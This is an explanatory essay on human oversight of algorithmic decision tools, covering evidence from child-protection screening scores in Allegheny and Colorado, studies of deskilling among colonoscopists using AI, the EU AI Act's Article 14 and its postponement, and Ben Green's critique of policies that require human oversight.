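The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, which estimated from public records how likely the children were to be placed outside the home or reported again. For children with the highest placement scores, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

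The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding some wrong values into the score, often zeros in place of a family's real history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores correctly and checked how screeners had responded to the wrong ones. No ethics board would have allowed an experiment that deliberately gave screeners wrong scores. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

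Screeners did pay attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score fell in the top category, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also caught many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified. Of the cases they investigated in this range, the county went on to offer services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. (These outcomes are selective labels too, because the county learned nothing about the families it didn't visit.)

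Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated noticeably fewer of these cases only in the top range. Even there, they investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly put in the category where dismissing a case required a supervisor's approval, compared with 66% of all cases shown in that category. The approval rule probably discouraged some good overrides.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners could correct the score because they still had the original records and the details of the call. The fault had not damaged the records, so a screener who looked up the family would see the history that the score had missed. Screeners also knew how to read the records because they had done the job before the score existed.

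However, the data don't show that any screener noticed an error. A screener who largely ignored the score and judged each case from the files would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The "correct" score was itself only a prediction, so a decision that agreed with it could still be wrong.

### A field experiment in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured what happened to the children. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, in a trial covering 4,681 children.

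The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model lacked. They were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

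The researchers avoided the selective-labels problem by using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
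| Hospital visits for injury, per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent hospital visits, per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The evidence is promising but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six changes was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index or the comparison of the worst 1%. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or on removals into foster care.

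The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw it, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But they seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen the score suffered less harm later, which suggests that these teams missed fewer children in danger. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams did not have it.

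The teams' notes suggest how this could happen. When teams had the score, they wrote more often about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. The score summarized a long history in one number, which may have freed them to think about the new allegation. The benefit came mainly in cases where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and was close to zero in the rest.

The score therefore seems to have helped by changing what people looked at, so counting good and bad overrides would have missed most of its value.

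The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Among children with below-average predicted risk, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

The experiment tested only augmentation, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills calculated how such a group would probably have done and concluded that workers with the score did better, which would be complementarity. Unlike the main result, that conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

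### Does reliance on AI erode the skill to override it?

The Allegheny screeners had learned their job before they started using the score. People who use a model from the start may never develop the same skill, and experienced people may lose theirs.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

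Something else that changed between the two periods may explain the drop. Sánchez mentions the season, other trends over time and the mix of patients. The mix of patients is perhaps the weakest of these explanations, because the review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports that patients in the later period were, if anything, more likely to have adenomas. The drop also remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups. Still, a comparison of two short periods in one country can't rule out the other explanations.

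A Norwegian study later looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
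|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, also found that detection without AI remained stable after AI came into use.

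These results are reassuring but don't rule out a smaller loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary practice over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few procedures in the last phase.

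The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, which could be how the habit of searching weakens.

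The Polish situation is the one that matters for overriding, because doctors have to catch a model's mistakes while they are using it. A skill that would return if the hospital switched the AI off doesn't help a patient treated while it is on. But neither study measured overrides. Noticing what the AI has missed depends partly on being able to find polyps without it, but a doctor could keep that ability and still lose the habit of checking.

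### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in law enforcement and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system. How far these measures go depends on the system's risks and the setting.

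Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which was the main failing of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

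None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, National Law Review reports. The postponement covers the whole part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. A broader duty already applies, which is to support staff in learning about the AI they use.

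### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some ban decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials are free to override the algorithm, and others require the human's part to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

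Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the way these rules require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes override in ways that add new biases. Green also argues that a rule relying on human oversight makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a human will catch its errors. If something goes wrong, the official who failed to intervene is blamed, rather than the people who built or bought the system.

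He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The usual reply is that human oversight matters for more than accuracy, because a judge can give reasons, hear an objection and answer for a decision in a way an algorithm can't. On this view, a person should decide even if they are no more accurate than the algorithm, because someone who goes to jail is entitled to have another human being take responsibility for the decision.

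This is a serious reason to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't show that responsibility makes overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

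An algorithm's advice can also weaken people's responsibility for decisions that are formally still theirs. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change that gave bail judges explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. Part of the blame then moves to the algorithm, which can't be held accountable.

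Another reply is that people sometimes do correct algorithms. The Allegheny screeners limited the damage from a fault that nobody had noticed, whereas a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score. The Colorado teams seem to have protected children better with the score than without it. These cases count against any claim that oversight can't work. But in both, workers had important information that the score left out or got wrong, and most of the bail judges had little such information. Green could accept all of this, since he proposes that agencies find out which situation they are in before they rely on oversight.

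Agencies might not be able to meet Green's standard. The Colorado trial ran for 17 months in one of the state's largest counties, and its main result only just reached statistical significance. A small agency could not run such a trial. If it had to prove that its oversight worked, it might have to give up a useful score. Its staff would then decide families' cases unaided, though the Colorado teams made better decisions with a score. A simpler test, such as inserting a few deliberately wrong scores into practice cases, would at least show whether staff notice large errors.

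The EU's postponement leaves time for something similar. Data Protection Report explains that European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, and that providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. Article 14 requires only that people be able to override a system, but the standards could also require evidence that they do so in the right cases.
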